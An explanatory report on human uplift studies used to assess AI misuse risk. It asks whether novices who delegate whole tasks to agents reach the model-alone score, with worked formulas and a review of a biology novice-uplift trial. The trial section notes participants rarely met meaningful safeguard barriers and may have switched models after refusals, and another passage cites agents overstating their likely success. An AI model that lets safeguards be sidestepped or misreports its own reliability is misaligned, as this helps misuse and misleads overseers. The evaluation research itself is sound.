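# Whether delegating whole tasks to AI agents helps novices match what the AI can do alone

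## The question and its terms

A human uplift study measures how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task. AI developers and governments use such studies to judge whether a model could help an unskilled person do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. In several of these studies, people using AI did worse than the same model did alone. Those participants mostly asked the model questions and acted on the answers. Newer systems can carry out a whole task, which raises the separate question of whether an unskilled person who delegates the task gets the result the system can achieve alone. The answer affects how to interpret every safety test that evaluates a model without human users.

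### One task done three ways

The treasurer of a village tennis club has never kept accounts. Her committee wants to know in which months of the past three years the club lost money. She can work this out from a folder of bank statements in two file formats, but the club occasionally moved money from its savings into its current account, and those deposits are not income.

An AI model can do the job without her. A tester gives it the folder and a written instruction, then compares its 36 monthly figures with a correct set. This produces a *model-alone score*, the result an AI system gets on a task when no human takes part after the task is set. Someone who understands accounts has already chosen the files, mentioned the savings transfers in the instruction and worked out the right answers.

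Now the treasurer does the job herself with a chat model open in another window. She asks for a spreadsheet formula, pastes it in, and asks why one total looks odd. This is *consultation*, which means asking a model for answers one at a time, then judging and using them oneself. She is a *novice*, someone with little or no training in the task's field, regardless of their experience with AI. The *assisted score* is the result people get when they work on the same task with the AI's help.

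Her work can go wrong at several points. A *briefing error* is a failure to tell the AI what is wanted or what it needs to know. She makes one if she never mentions the savings transfers, because the model then has no reason to exclude them. A *verification error* is rejecting a right output or accepting a wrong one. She makes one if she throws out a correct figure for March because it looks too low, or keeps a wrong one for June. An *integration error* is combining or carrying out correct pieces wrongly. Even if every answer she receives is correct, she can paste a formula into the wrong column, or join a file with American dates to one with British dates.

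Suppose 30 of 100 treasurers get every month right with the internet alone, 50 of 100 do with the chat model, and the model by itself succeeds in 85 of 100 runs. *Uplift*, how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone, is 20 points. But the treasurers using the model still score 35 points below the model by itself. This shortfall is *assisted underperformance*, an assisted score below the model-alone score on the same task. The model helped the treasurers a lot, but they gained only 20 of the 55 points they would have gained by matching it.

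In the third version, the treasurer gives the folder to an *agent*, an AI model that plans, uses tools, sees the results and continues until it stops or finishes. A model becomes an agent through its *scaffold*, the software around it that provides tools, memory and a loop, so the same model can be used in a chat window or in an agent. The treasurer types one sentence about what the committee wants. This is *delegation*, which means giving an AI system a goal and leaving it to handle the steps and connect them. The agent opens the files, writes a small program, finds that the running balance doesn't match the bank's, corrects the date order and returns a chart.

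She no longer does the pasting and joining, which removes most of her chances of making an integration error, but she still has to remember the savings transfers. If she forgets them, the agent may work them out from the statements, ask her, or guess. At the end she has a finished chart and must decide whether to believe it. That decision is easy for some tasks because they end in *recognisable success*, a result that anyone can see is right, such as a code that a contest website accepts. Her chart is harder to judge because its closing balance can match the bank's to the penny while a transfer from savings still makes a bad March look like a good one.

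Delegation is also a matter of degree.

| What she hands over | Example | What stays with her |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | A formula that adds up a month | Choosing the steps, joining them, checking each one |
| A subtask | Turning all the statements into one clean list | Dividing up the work and fitting the pieces together |
| A whole task | The monthly chart, from the folder | The brief, the check at the end, the use of the chart |
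| A whole project | Putting the club's finances in order this year | The aim, decisions the agent refers back, anything that needs her in person |

In practice, consultation and delegation overlap. Someone who approves an agent's every step is close to consulting it, and someone who pastes an entire problem into a chat window and copies out the reply has delegated the problem, though without an agent's tools. So a study's label ("chat" or "agent") is a poor guide to how much work people delegated.

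### Why developers and governments measure uplift

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies three main methods of evaluating misuse: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and human uplift trials. Automated tests are repeatable and broad, but they poorly reproduce the back-and-forth of real misuse. In red-teaming, specialists try to draw dangerous output from a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that the exercise ends as soon as such output appears, so it doesn't show whether a user could have acted on the output or whether a web search would have served as well. An uplift trial addresses both points by comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not.

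Developers have written this comparison into their rules for releasing models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors, enough for them to create known threats. The assistance is measured against the tools available in 2021, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model externally. Another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), refers to "material uplift" beyond other public research or tools and specifies controlled trials to measure it.

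Governments ask for similar evidence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for providers to evaluate their models by methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code also calls for evaluations to match the capabilities of potential misusers, including by adapting scaffolding and tools, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

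Which score should count remains unsettled. OpenAI's framework contains both kinds of threshold. Its "High" level for biology concerns what a novice can do with the model, while its "High" level for cybersecurity includes a model that automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, without mentioning novices. Many other thresholds are ambiguous. They refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert-level work without specifying whether the human baseline already has AI help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) attributes this gap partly to loose vocabulary. The research organisation RAND uses "uplift" for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next.

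The ambiguity matters most when the two scores diverge, because the choice of score can then determine whether the model is restricted. If the danger line in the treasurer example is 60, the assisted score of 50 falls below it and the model-alone score of 85 is well above it. A developer who relies on the assisted score releases the model without extra safeguards, which is a mistake if users soon learn to get more out of it. A developer who relies on the model-alone score restricts a useful product, perhaps unnecessarily, if the 85 depended on an expert's instruction that no novice could have written.

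Part of the trouble is that the two scores measure different things. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run uplift studies or were running them. One said that people often confuse how well users do a task with AI now with how well they would do after a few years of getting better at using it. Trials measure current performance, but release decisions depend on later performance. Another interviewee expected a complete newcomer to generative AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. An assisted score can therefore go out of date as users gain practice. It can also go out of date when they switch from a chat window to an agent, which could happen much faster because it requires changing products rather than learning a skill.

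Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend that every uplift study report results for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They also ask researchers to set in advance, and where possible vary, the conditions most likely to raise uplift, including "agentic wrappers", which are scaffolds in the sense used above. They hold that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That is a reason to lean towards the higher score when in doubt, but not a measure of how large the doubt is.

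### The finding that people can drag a model down

Assisted underperformance predates the worry about AI misuse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

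The average matters less here than how the results differ depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, which is the usual position of a novice with a strong model, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two tasks from a single research group show the pattern, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the pair 69%. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI. In the terms above, the people with the most to gain from the AI would then be the most prone to verification error.

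On its own, this evidence has only limited relevance to agents. Most of the systems were older AI, not today's generative models. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, and in more than 95% of the systems a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. This is the narrowest form of consultation, in which the AI gives a single answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Only three experiments assigned subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was a gain of 0.22, but the interval ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87, so there could easily be no effect.

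*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the evidence to cover newer systems, drawing on 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the labour. That is encouraging for delegation, though the analysis was exploratory and studies that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways. The shortfall therefore persists with newer models. It also appears in tasks chosen for their bearing on misuse. In the biology trial reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang,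 Knight and colleagues, 2026), models working alone often beat the novices who were using them.

### Three views of what delegation does

One view is that delegation removes the human bottleneck. A novice who consults an AI has to phrase each question, judge the answer and fit it to the rest of the work, perhaps dozens of times in a long task. An agent needs her only at the start and the end. In between, it gets feedback from the work itself, such as a program that crashes or a balance that doesn't match, and that feedback is often better than a novice's opinion. If this is right, assisted scores from chat trials understate what unskilled people will soon be able to do, and the model's score on its own is the better forecast.

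The opposing view is that delegation only moves the bottleneck to writing the brief, checking the result and using it. The model-alone score already depends on human skill, because the tester supplied a good instruction and had the answers, and the novice has neither. Delegating may even make the novice miss something. For example, a treasurer who goes through the statements line by line might notice a deposit marked "from savings", but one who sees only the chart will not. An agent that misunderstands the goal can also do a lot of work based on that mistake before anyone checks. Some results are useless until a person does something with them, for example at a laboratory bench, where the agent cannot do the physical work. On this view, a novice with an agent stays well below the model-alone score, and a better agent closes the gap only to the extent that it can make up for a bad brief and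 a user who cannot check the result.

The remaining view is that the outcome depends on the task and the user. The existing data fit this view well. Sampling error could not explain 97.7% of the variation among results in the 2024 meta-analysis, and the hotel review and bird tasks gave opposite results even though the AI was equally accurate on both. But "it depends" can explain any result after the fact, so it is worth considering only if it is stated as predictions beforehand. One such version would be that delegation brings a novice close to the model-alone score when success is recognisable, the work stays on a computer from start to finish, and the goal fits in a sentence or two. Under this version, delegation fails to do so when a wrong result looks just like a right one, when the brief requires knowledge the novice lacks, or when someone has to carry out the result by hand.

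These views can be tested by comparing novices who consult a model, novices who delegate to it, and an agent running on the same model with no novice, all on the same tasks. If delegation removes the bottleneck, the delegating novices should do about as well as the agent on every kind of task. If it moves the bottleneck, they should fall short even where the agent does well, mostly because of what they asked for and what they accepted. If the effect depends on the task, they should match the agent on problems like a contest code and fall short on problems like the treasurer's chart.

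## How handing over a task could remove errors or move them

Whether delegation removes the human bottleneck or only moves it depends on how often a few things go right. A small model, with one formula for consultation and one for delegation, illustrates the disagreement. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has fitted the formulas to data.

### Consulting, one answer at a time

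Take a task that needs a single answer, such as whether the tennis club lost money in March. Let m be the chance that the model is right, a the chance that the novice keeps a right answer, and r the chance that she repairs a wrong one. She succeeds if the model is right and she keeps its answer, or if the model is wrong and she repairs it:

success by consultation = m·a + (1 − m)·r

With m = 0.6, a = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the first part is 0.36 and the second is 0.04. So she succeeds 40% of the time with a model that would succeed 60% of the time alone.

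Her score falls below the model's whenever m·a + (1 − m)·r < m, which rearranges to:

(1 − m)·r < m·(1 − a)

The left side is the share of all cases in which she corrects a wrong answer, and the right side is the share in which she spoils a right one. She corrects 4% and spoils 24%, which accounts for the 20 points she loses. Solving for m shows that a novice with these habits scores below any model that is right more than 20% of the time. A better model gives her more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. If m rises to 0.9, her score climbs from 40% to 55% but her shortfall grows from 20 points to 35, so uplift and assisted underperformance can increase together.

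Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, derive a condition of the same form for when an AI working alone beats a person it advises. In their proof, they split both a and r into the person's own skill and her response to advice. When the advice is right, she ends up with the right answer if she would have been right anyway, or if she was wrong and switches. When the advice is wrong, she ends up with the right answer only if she would have been right anyway and ignores it. A complete novice would almost never have been right anyway, so her r is close to zero. The best she can do is accept all the advice, which gives her exactly the model's score, because rejecting any of it risks losing a right answer and gains her almost nothing.

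Measured values are less extreme. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. People who first disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer in only 34% of cases, while people who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 80%. Combined with how often each kind of disagreement arose, those rates put *a* at roughly 0.82 and *r* at roughly 0.45, for a joint score of about 73%. That is a rough calculation from averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice beat the AI. It also overstates how well novices would do on tasks with more than two possible answers. With only two, anyone who rejects the wrong answer has found the right one, whereas a treasurer who rejects a wrong formula still has to find a correct one.

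Telling people to trust AI more or less doesn't ensure that they catch its errors either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and a person follows it two thirds of the time. The person's accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they override.

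People who know the subject can do much better than the formula's novice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players answered a question, saw suggestions from two AI agents, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and an agent picked at random from their two was right 59% of the time. Their final answers were right 82% of the time, slightly above the 78% they would have scored by always choosing correctly between the two agents. Teams kept 98% of their own right answers and took up a right suggestion 94% of the time. But these were skilled players in their own field, and the organisers wrote the questions so that people and AI would have different weaknesses. The treasurer has little knowledge of her own to make up for the AI's mistakes.

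### Handing over the whole job

Now the treasurer asks an agent for the finished chart. Let s be the chance that her brief is adequate, A the chance that the agent correctly finishes an adequately briefed task, and d the chance that she recognises a right result and uses it:

success by delegation = s·A·d

Suppose s = 0.8 and d = 0.9. If the agent's A is 0.5, her chance of success is 36%, which is worse than the 40% she got by consulting. If A is 0.8, her chance rises to 58%, so delegating is better. The two options are equal when 0.8 × 0.9 × A = 0.40, which makes A about 0.56.

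Delegation can beat consultation and still not match the agent. A is the model's score when it does the whole task alone, and the novice gets s times d of that score, or 72% of it, however capable the agent is. Even with a perfect agent, she would fail 28% of the time. The view that delegation removes the bottleneck implies that s and d are close to 1. The opposing view is that they are well below 1 for a novice, and the third is that they are high for some tasks and low for others.

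Multiplying the three chances treats them as independent, which they rarely are. A task that is hard to do is usually also hard to describe and check. If half of all tasks are easy (s, A and d all equal 1) and half are hard (s = 0.6, A = 0.6 and d = 0.8), the averages are still 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, but overall success is 64% instead of 58%. Even the 64% is misleading, because success is certain on the easy half and only 29% on the hard half, which is mostly what matters to anyone worried about misuse.

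The agent can also change s. If it asks about the savings transfers or finds them itself, a brief that would have made another agent fail may be good enough. Better agents could therefore close some of the gap that seems permanent when s is treated as fixed. The formula also leaves out what happens after a failure. It assigns zero both to a novice who knows she has no usable chart and to one who presents a wrong chart to the committee.

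A on a long task also measures something different from m on one question. If the job needs three separate answers and the treasurer has a 40% chance of getting each one right, consultation succeeds 6% of the time, and the break-even A drops from 0.56 to about 0.09. This favours delegation on long tasks, but A falls with length too. An agent that got each step right 90% of the time, and never caught a mistake, would finish a ten-step task correctly only 35% of the time. High scores on single questions are therefore weak evidence about A unless the agent can notice and fix its own mistakes.

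### What the loop takes over

The scaffold gives an agent its chances to fix mistakes. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, describe the usual design as a loop of planning, acting and observing. The model plans a step, the scaffold runs the command, and the model uses the output to plan the next one. The loop ends when the agent submits a valid answer or runs out of turns or resources. Each part of the loop does something that a person consulting a chat model has to do herself.

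| Part of the loop | What happens | What the novice would otherwise do | Error it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model breaks the goal into steps | Think of each question and phrase it | Briefing errors during the task |
| Act | The scaffold runs the model's command or program | Copy each answer into the right place | Integration errors |
| Observe | The scaffold returns the output, including error messages | Tell the model what happened | Briefing errors, such as leaving out the message that explains the fault |
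| Correct | The model revises the step and tries again | Decide whether the answer was wrong, and why | Verification errors during the task |

The last row depends most on the kind of task, because the loop corrects only mistakes that show up in what the agent observes. If the agent's program crashes on an American date, the agent can see from the error message that something is wrong and fix it without the novice's judgement. If the program counts a savings transfer as income, it runs without an error, so the novice still has to catch the mistake.

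The gain from the second row is easier to calculate. Suppose a chat user has to move ten pieces of work between the model and her spreadsheet, and gets each transfer right 95% of the time. Even if every answer from the model is perfect, she will get all ten transfers right only about 60% of the time. If delegation leaves her with two handovers, one for the brief and one for the result, and she still gets each right 95% of the time, she will get both right about 90% of the time.

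*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on simulated telephone support problems, such as a customer with no mobile data. In one version, the agent controlled everything, including the customer's phone. In the other, it had to tell the customer what to check and which settings to change. Success was about 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to work through the customer, even though the customer's actions were as simple as turning off airplane mode. Another AI model played the customer and made mistakes of its own, and the agents used models from early 2025, so the size of the drop may not be the same for current agents working with real people. The result is most relevant to tasks that an agent cannot finish at a computer, where a person has to carry out some of the steps.

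Fewer handovers also make each remaining one more important. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that longer autonomous tasks give users fewer chances to intervene and make the first specification and the final check matter more.

### Trying again

An agent that usually fails can still be useful to a novice who can run it repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). A novice who can tell when a result is right can submit each one until one works, so her chance of success is 83%. If she can't tell, she has to pick one of the five blindly, and her chance is still 30%.

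Most real tasks fall in between. Suppose she accepts 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones, and stops at the first result she accepts. Within five attempts, she ends up with a right result 61% of the time. If she accepts half of the wrong results, that falls to 43%. Being able to reject wrong results therefore helps her when she can retry. It made almost no difference in the consultation example because she had no way to replace them.

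This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent. If the agent always succeeds on 30% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its average success rate is still 30%, but five attempts solve no more tasks than one. Real agents probably fall between these two extremes. The brief can also cause repeated failures, because every attempt uses the same brief, with the sentence about savings missing.

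Comparing attempts can partly make up for the lack of an outside check. If right answers match and wrong answers differ, a novice can pick the answer that comes up twice without understanding it. This fails when the attempts share a mistake. In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that when both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams that had been right abandoned their own answer more than 10% of the time.

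People can also retry with a chat model, and some competitors in a hacking contest kept repeating their requests in the hope of a better answer. Retrying takes people less effort with an agent because it can carry each attempt through to a result and, where a machine can check the result, submit it too.

### Whether people know when to delegate

All of this assumes that the novice delegates when she should. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested that choice by asking participants to match each of 100 photographs to one of ten categories, such as breeds of dog. An image-recognition AI got 77% right, and people working alone averaged 71.7%. Another group, who could pass any picture to the AI without seeing its answer, averaged 74.0%, not significantly better than people alone and still below the AI. When the AI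 instead passed the pictures it was unsure of to a person, accuracy reached 87.0%.

Participants sensibly delegated the pictures they felt unsure about rather than avoiding the AI, but on the harder pictures, how certain they felt had almost no relation to the real difficulty. When the researchers taught people to keep only the pictures they were certain of, the share they delegated rose from 13% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%. Enforcing the rule automatically raised accuracy to 77.5%. In a further experiment, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues showed participants the right answer and the AI's answer after every picture, and neither delegation nor accuracy changed noticeably. The researchers conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", an accurate sense of what they know.

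Metaknowledge matters when a person and an AI have similar abilities and the aim is to send each picture to whichever will get it right. A participant who delegated all 100 pictures would have scored 77% without any self-knowledge, beating the average of those who chose case by case. Similarly, a novice who is far weaker than the agent at every part of a task is right to hand over the whole task. The experiment is more worrying for people with some skill, who may keep the parts they wrongly think they can do.

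She also needs a fair idea of what the AI can do. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work through grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed from task to task. Each time, they accepted the AI's output or acted on their own. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy drove that choice more than their confidence in themselves did. They revised those beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next, so someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If agents work the same way, a person whose chat model has performed poorly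 may hesitate to give an agent a job it could do.

People time their decisions about real agents poorly, but this does not always do much harm. In another part of the trivia tournaments, an agent could answer on its own as soon as it was confident, and a wrong answer lost the team points and its turn. Teams could silence an agent for the rest of a game. Gor and colleagues calculated that only 9% of these decisions came at the best moment and that 73% came too late, after the agent had had more chances to lose points. Even so, eight of the nine teams did better than they would have by leaving their agents on throughout, and they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. However, they had feedback after every question, while someone who delegates a single long task gets none until it is over.

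Asking an agent whether it will succeed doesn't help much. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks.

A novice may have little reason to check the AI's result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it, or delegate it and check. The model counts a success when the AI is right, or when the worker catches an error and redoes the task correctly. It assumes that checking never spoils a right answer, so checking can only help. But catching an error helps only if the worker can do the task herself. A novice usually can't, so it is rational for her to accept the output unchecked. The paper also shows that tiny differences in checking ability can determine whether a worker checks carefully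 or not at all. The model leaves out the option of running the agent again, which would give a novice more reason to check.

The evidence on how well people judge agents' work comes mostly from everyday tasks. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested 248 people using a simulated assistant for jobs such as paying a credit card bill and booking a repair. The assistant carried out the tasks correctly 52% of the time, and people's trust matched the outcome 64% of the time. Trusting every result would have matched it 52% of the time, so people's judgement added 12 points. The 64% combines right results that people trusted with wrong ones that they doubted, so it isn't a measure of d. But it makes a d of 0.9 look optimistic for tasks where success is hard to recognise, particularly in an unfamiliar field. General familiarity with AI may not help much. According to a summary of recent research in *SCAN*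 (2026), people who rely more on generative AI detect fewer of its errors without becoming less confident, and greater AI literacy does not solve the problem.

Experience with particular failures may do more. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 ways in which agents depart from what their users wanted, based on Reddit posts, and reports how 73 experienced users rated them. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. These ratings are opinions, not measured detection rates, but they suggest that d starts low for a newcomer, especially for serious failures, and rises as she encounters more failures.

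## Novices using chat models on biology problems at a computer

The rates in the consultation formula were invented, so they are not evidence of how far novices fall short on tasks that matter for misuse. The biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, published in February 2026, gives a better idea. It scored novices with only the internet, novices with AI models, and the models alone on the same sets of problems. All the work took place at a computer, so nobody needed laboratory skills. Participants consulted models rather than delegating to agents, but their results and working notes offer some clues about what delegation would have changed.

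### Two cohorts and two designs

Of the 57 participants, ten had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology and film. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long coding task, with or without models.

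Alternating the conditions cancels out differences in ability between people, but it makes six of the eight task sets depend on just ten participants. Participants could also use what they learned from a model on one question to answer a later internet-only question, which would make uplift look smaller. The coding cohort avoids that problem because each person worked in only one condition. However, with about 15 people on each task, a few strong programmers in one group could change the result.

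Participants with AI used a tool that connected them to several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through. They could also request a report once an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes up what it finds. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a typical multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour, participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it.

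Some of these biology novices had evaluated language models or practised writing prompts, and some were expert red-teamers. Unfamiliarity with chat models probably does not explain all of their difficulties. One participant's notes mention past laboratory work, so at least one was not strictly a novice. The researchers paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, which gave participants little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist than someone with a strong motive.

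### What the 4.16 means

After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. The odds ratio was 4.16, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as a ratio of accuracies, describing novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, does the same, rounding the figure to "roughly 4x more accurate".

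Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% gives odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as those without. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes more common. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to only 81%, which is 1.6 times as high. The uplift is clear, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which would raise an accuracy of 5% to between about 12% and 27%.

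Accuracy was low partly because the marking was strict. On three of the tests, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as right only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.051 with the internet and 0.277 with models. Expert virologists working without AI scored 0.222, but the novices' lead over them partly reflects extra time, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90.

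### Below the models on two tests, level or ahead on two others

The novices gained a lot from the models, but on some tests they still scored well below them.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | 0.422 | 0.633 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
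| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 0.278 | 0.107 (average model), 0.211 (best model) |

The novices scored about half as high as the models on the molecular biology test and about two thirds as high on LAB-Bench. Under strict marking, a small amount of second-guessing could cause a shortfall this large. If a model judges all seven statements in a question correctly and a novice has a 5% chance of overturning each judgement, she will leave the whole answer intact only about 70% of the time.

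The comparison is somewhat unfair to both the novices and the models. The model scores on these two tests appear to come from the best model on each, and a novice could not have known in advance which model to choose. If she had given every question to a model chosen at random, she would probably have gained less than the table suggests. But the models received each question in a single prompt with no worked examples, while the novices could search the web, compare models and take their time. An agent with a search tool might have scored higher, which would make the real shortfall larger.

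Zhang and colleagues also describe the overall result inconsistently. They write in the abstract that models alone often beat assisted novices, but in an appendix caption they write that assisted novices outperformed all the other groups on average, across the tests that also had expert scores. The results for individual tests are a safer guide than either summary.

On the human pathogen test, novices using models matched the average score of the models alone, so handing each question to a randomly chosen model would not have raised their score. They had scored 0.104 with only the internet, so they were not contributing much biology of their own. They may have corrected about as many wrong answers as they introduced, perhaps by choosing well when models disagreed. This test has the same format as the molecular biology test, and the same small cohort took both, so question format by itself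 does not determine whether people lower a model's score.

The novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam probably amounts to about one question. They answered five of 18 questions correctly, or 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model. The 95% interval around the novices' score runs from roughly 10% to 53%, so the model's score falls well within it. Some participants also found questions from the exam posted in full online, so the researchers ended data collection on it early.

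Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add more on open-ended problems. That is possible, though their table of formats lists this exam as choosing a single answer. A simpler explanation, based on the consultation formula, is that the average model was right only 11% of the time, so novices had few right answers to replace with wrong ones. If so, the exception is weak evidence about delegation to stronger models.

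### What the novices did with the answers

To find out how participants worked, the researchers had a language model tag particular behaviours in the participants' notes, without telling it who had used AI. According to the tags, 83.1% of assisted participants tried to verify a model's output at least once, and 51.9% were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. About 80% asked a model directly for the answer to a question.

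Most of the novices checked what they read, so these figures suggest that blind acceptance wasn't why they fell short. But checking helps only if they can understand the sources. One participant in the internet-only condition complained that the sources were far too complex to understand. A novice with a model faces the same sources when she tries to confirm its answer. She may reject a right answer because a paper seems to contradict it, or keep a wrong one because a paper uses the same terms.

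Having several models gave participants another way to check answers, but it also gave them more decisions to make. One participant found that two models disagreed about a detail of a procedure and had to do outside research to settle it. Another noticed that a model's answer changed depending on whether the prompt included the answer choices. Leaving the choices out is a briefing error, which can happen even when the complete question is on the screen. The notes do not show how many marks participants lost to each kind of error, and no tag is specific to integration errors.

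Participants were also overconfident. When they reported 100% confidence, their accuracy averaged about 45% with models and about 35% without, so models brought confidence somewhat closer to accuracy. If people judge an agent's finished work the same way, their confidence will be a poor guide to whether they should use the work.

The tags are only a rough measure. All the percentages for assisted participants correspond to whole numbers out of 77, although only 57 people took part. Each record is probably one person's work on one task set, which gives the ten people in the non-science cohort extra weight. The annotating model also tagged "LLM refusal" in 22.1% of the internet-only records, even though those participants had no model.

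The same caution applies to the most widely repeated finding about safeguards. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, which ran the trial with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that nearly 90% of participants indicated no meaningful barriers to getting sensitive information. The figure is the share of participants whose notes contained no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The researchers asked participants to describe moments when a model was unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but did not ask specifically about safeguards. Some participants may have been refused by one model, switched to another and not mentioned it.

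### Would accepting every answer have helped?

Zhang and colleagues report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but they give no figure for the strength of this association. The finding seems to favour handing over as much as possible, although even a strong association would not show that deference caused the better results.

Differences in question difficulty could also make deference go with high scores, even if deference had no effect on them. On easy questions, the models tend to agree and be right, so a novice has no reason to doubt them. On hard questions, the models contradict each other, so she starts looking for other sources and often ends up wrong whatever she does. Participants who chose better models would also have had good reason to defer more. A proper test would randomly assign some participants to submit a model's answer unchanged.

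The model-alone scores are better evidence because they show roughly what novices would have scored by deferring completely to the model. Deferring to the best model would have nearly doubled a novice's score on the molecular biology test and raised it by half on LAB-Bench. Deferring to an average model would have made no difference on the human pathogen test and lowered the novice's score on Humanity's Last Exam. Complete deference therefore looks like good advice when a strong model is available and the novice knows which one it is.

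That still doesn't show that delegation would work on a real project. In a test question, an expert has already defined the task and often listed the possible answers. On a longer task, a novice who accepts every answer the model gives can still write poor instructions or combine the answers incorrectly.

### The tasks labelled "agentic"

The paper labels two of the eight task sets "agentic", but this describes the type of task and doesn't mean that novices delegated the work to agents. Zhang and colleagues describe the human participants as having the same tool for these tasks as for the others, with interfaces to several models. They mention no agent that could write, run and correct a program for the participants. The closest thing to an agent was Deep Research, which participants used in 37.5% of all assisted tasks. It searches on its own but produces a report, which a novice still has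 to turn into a solution.

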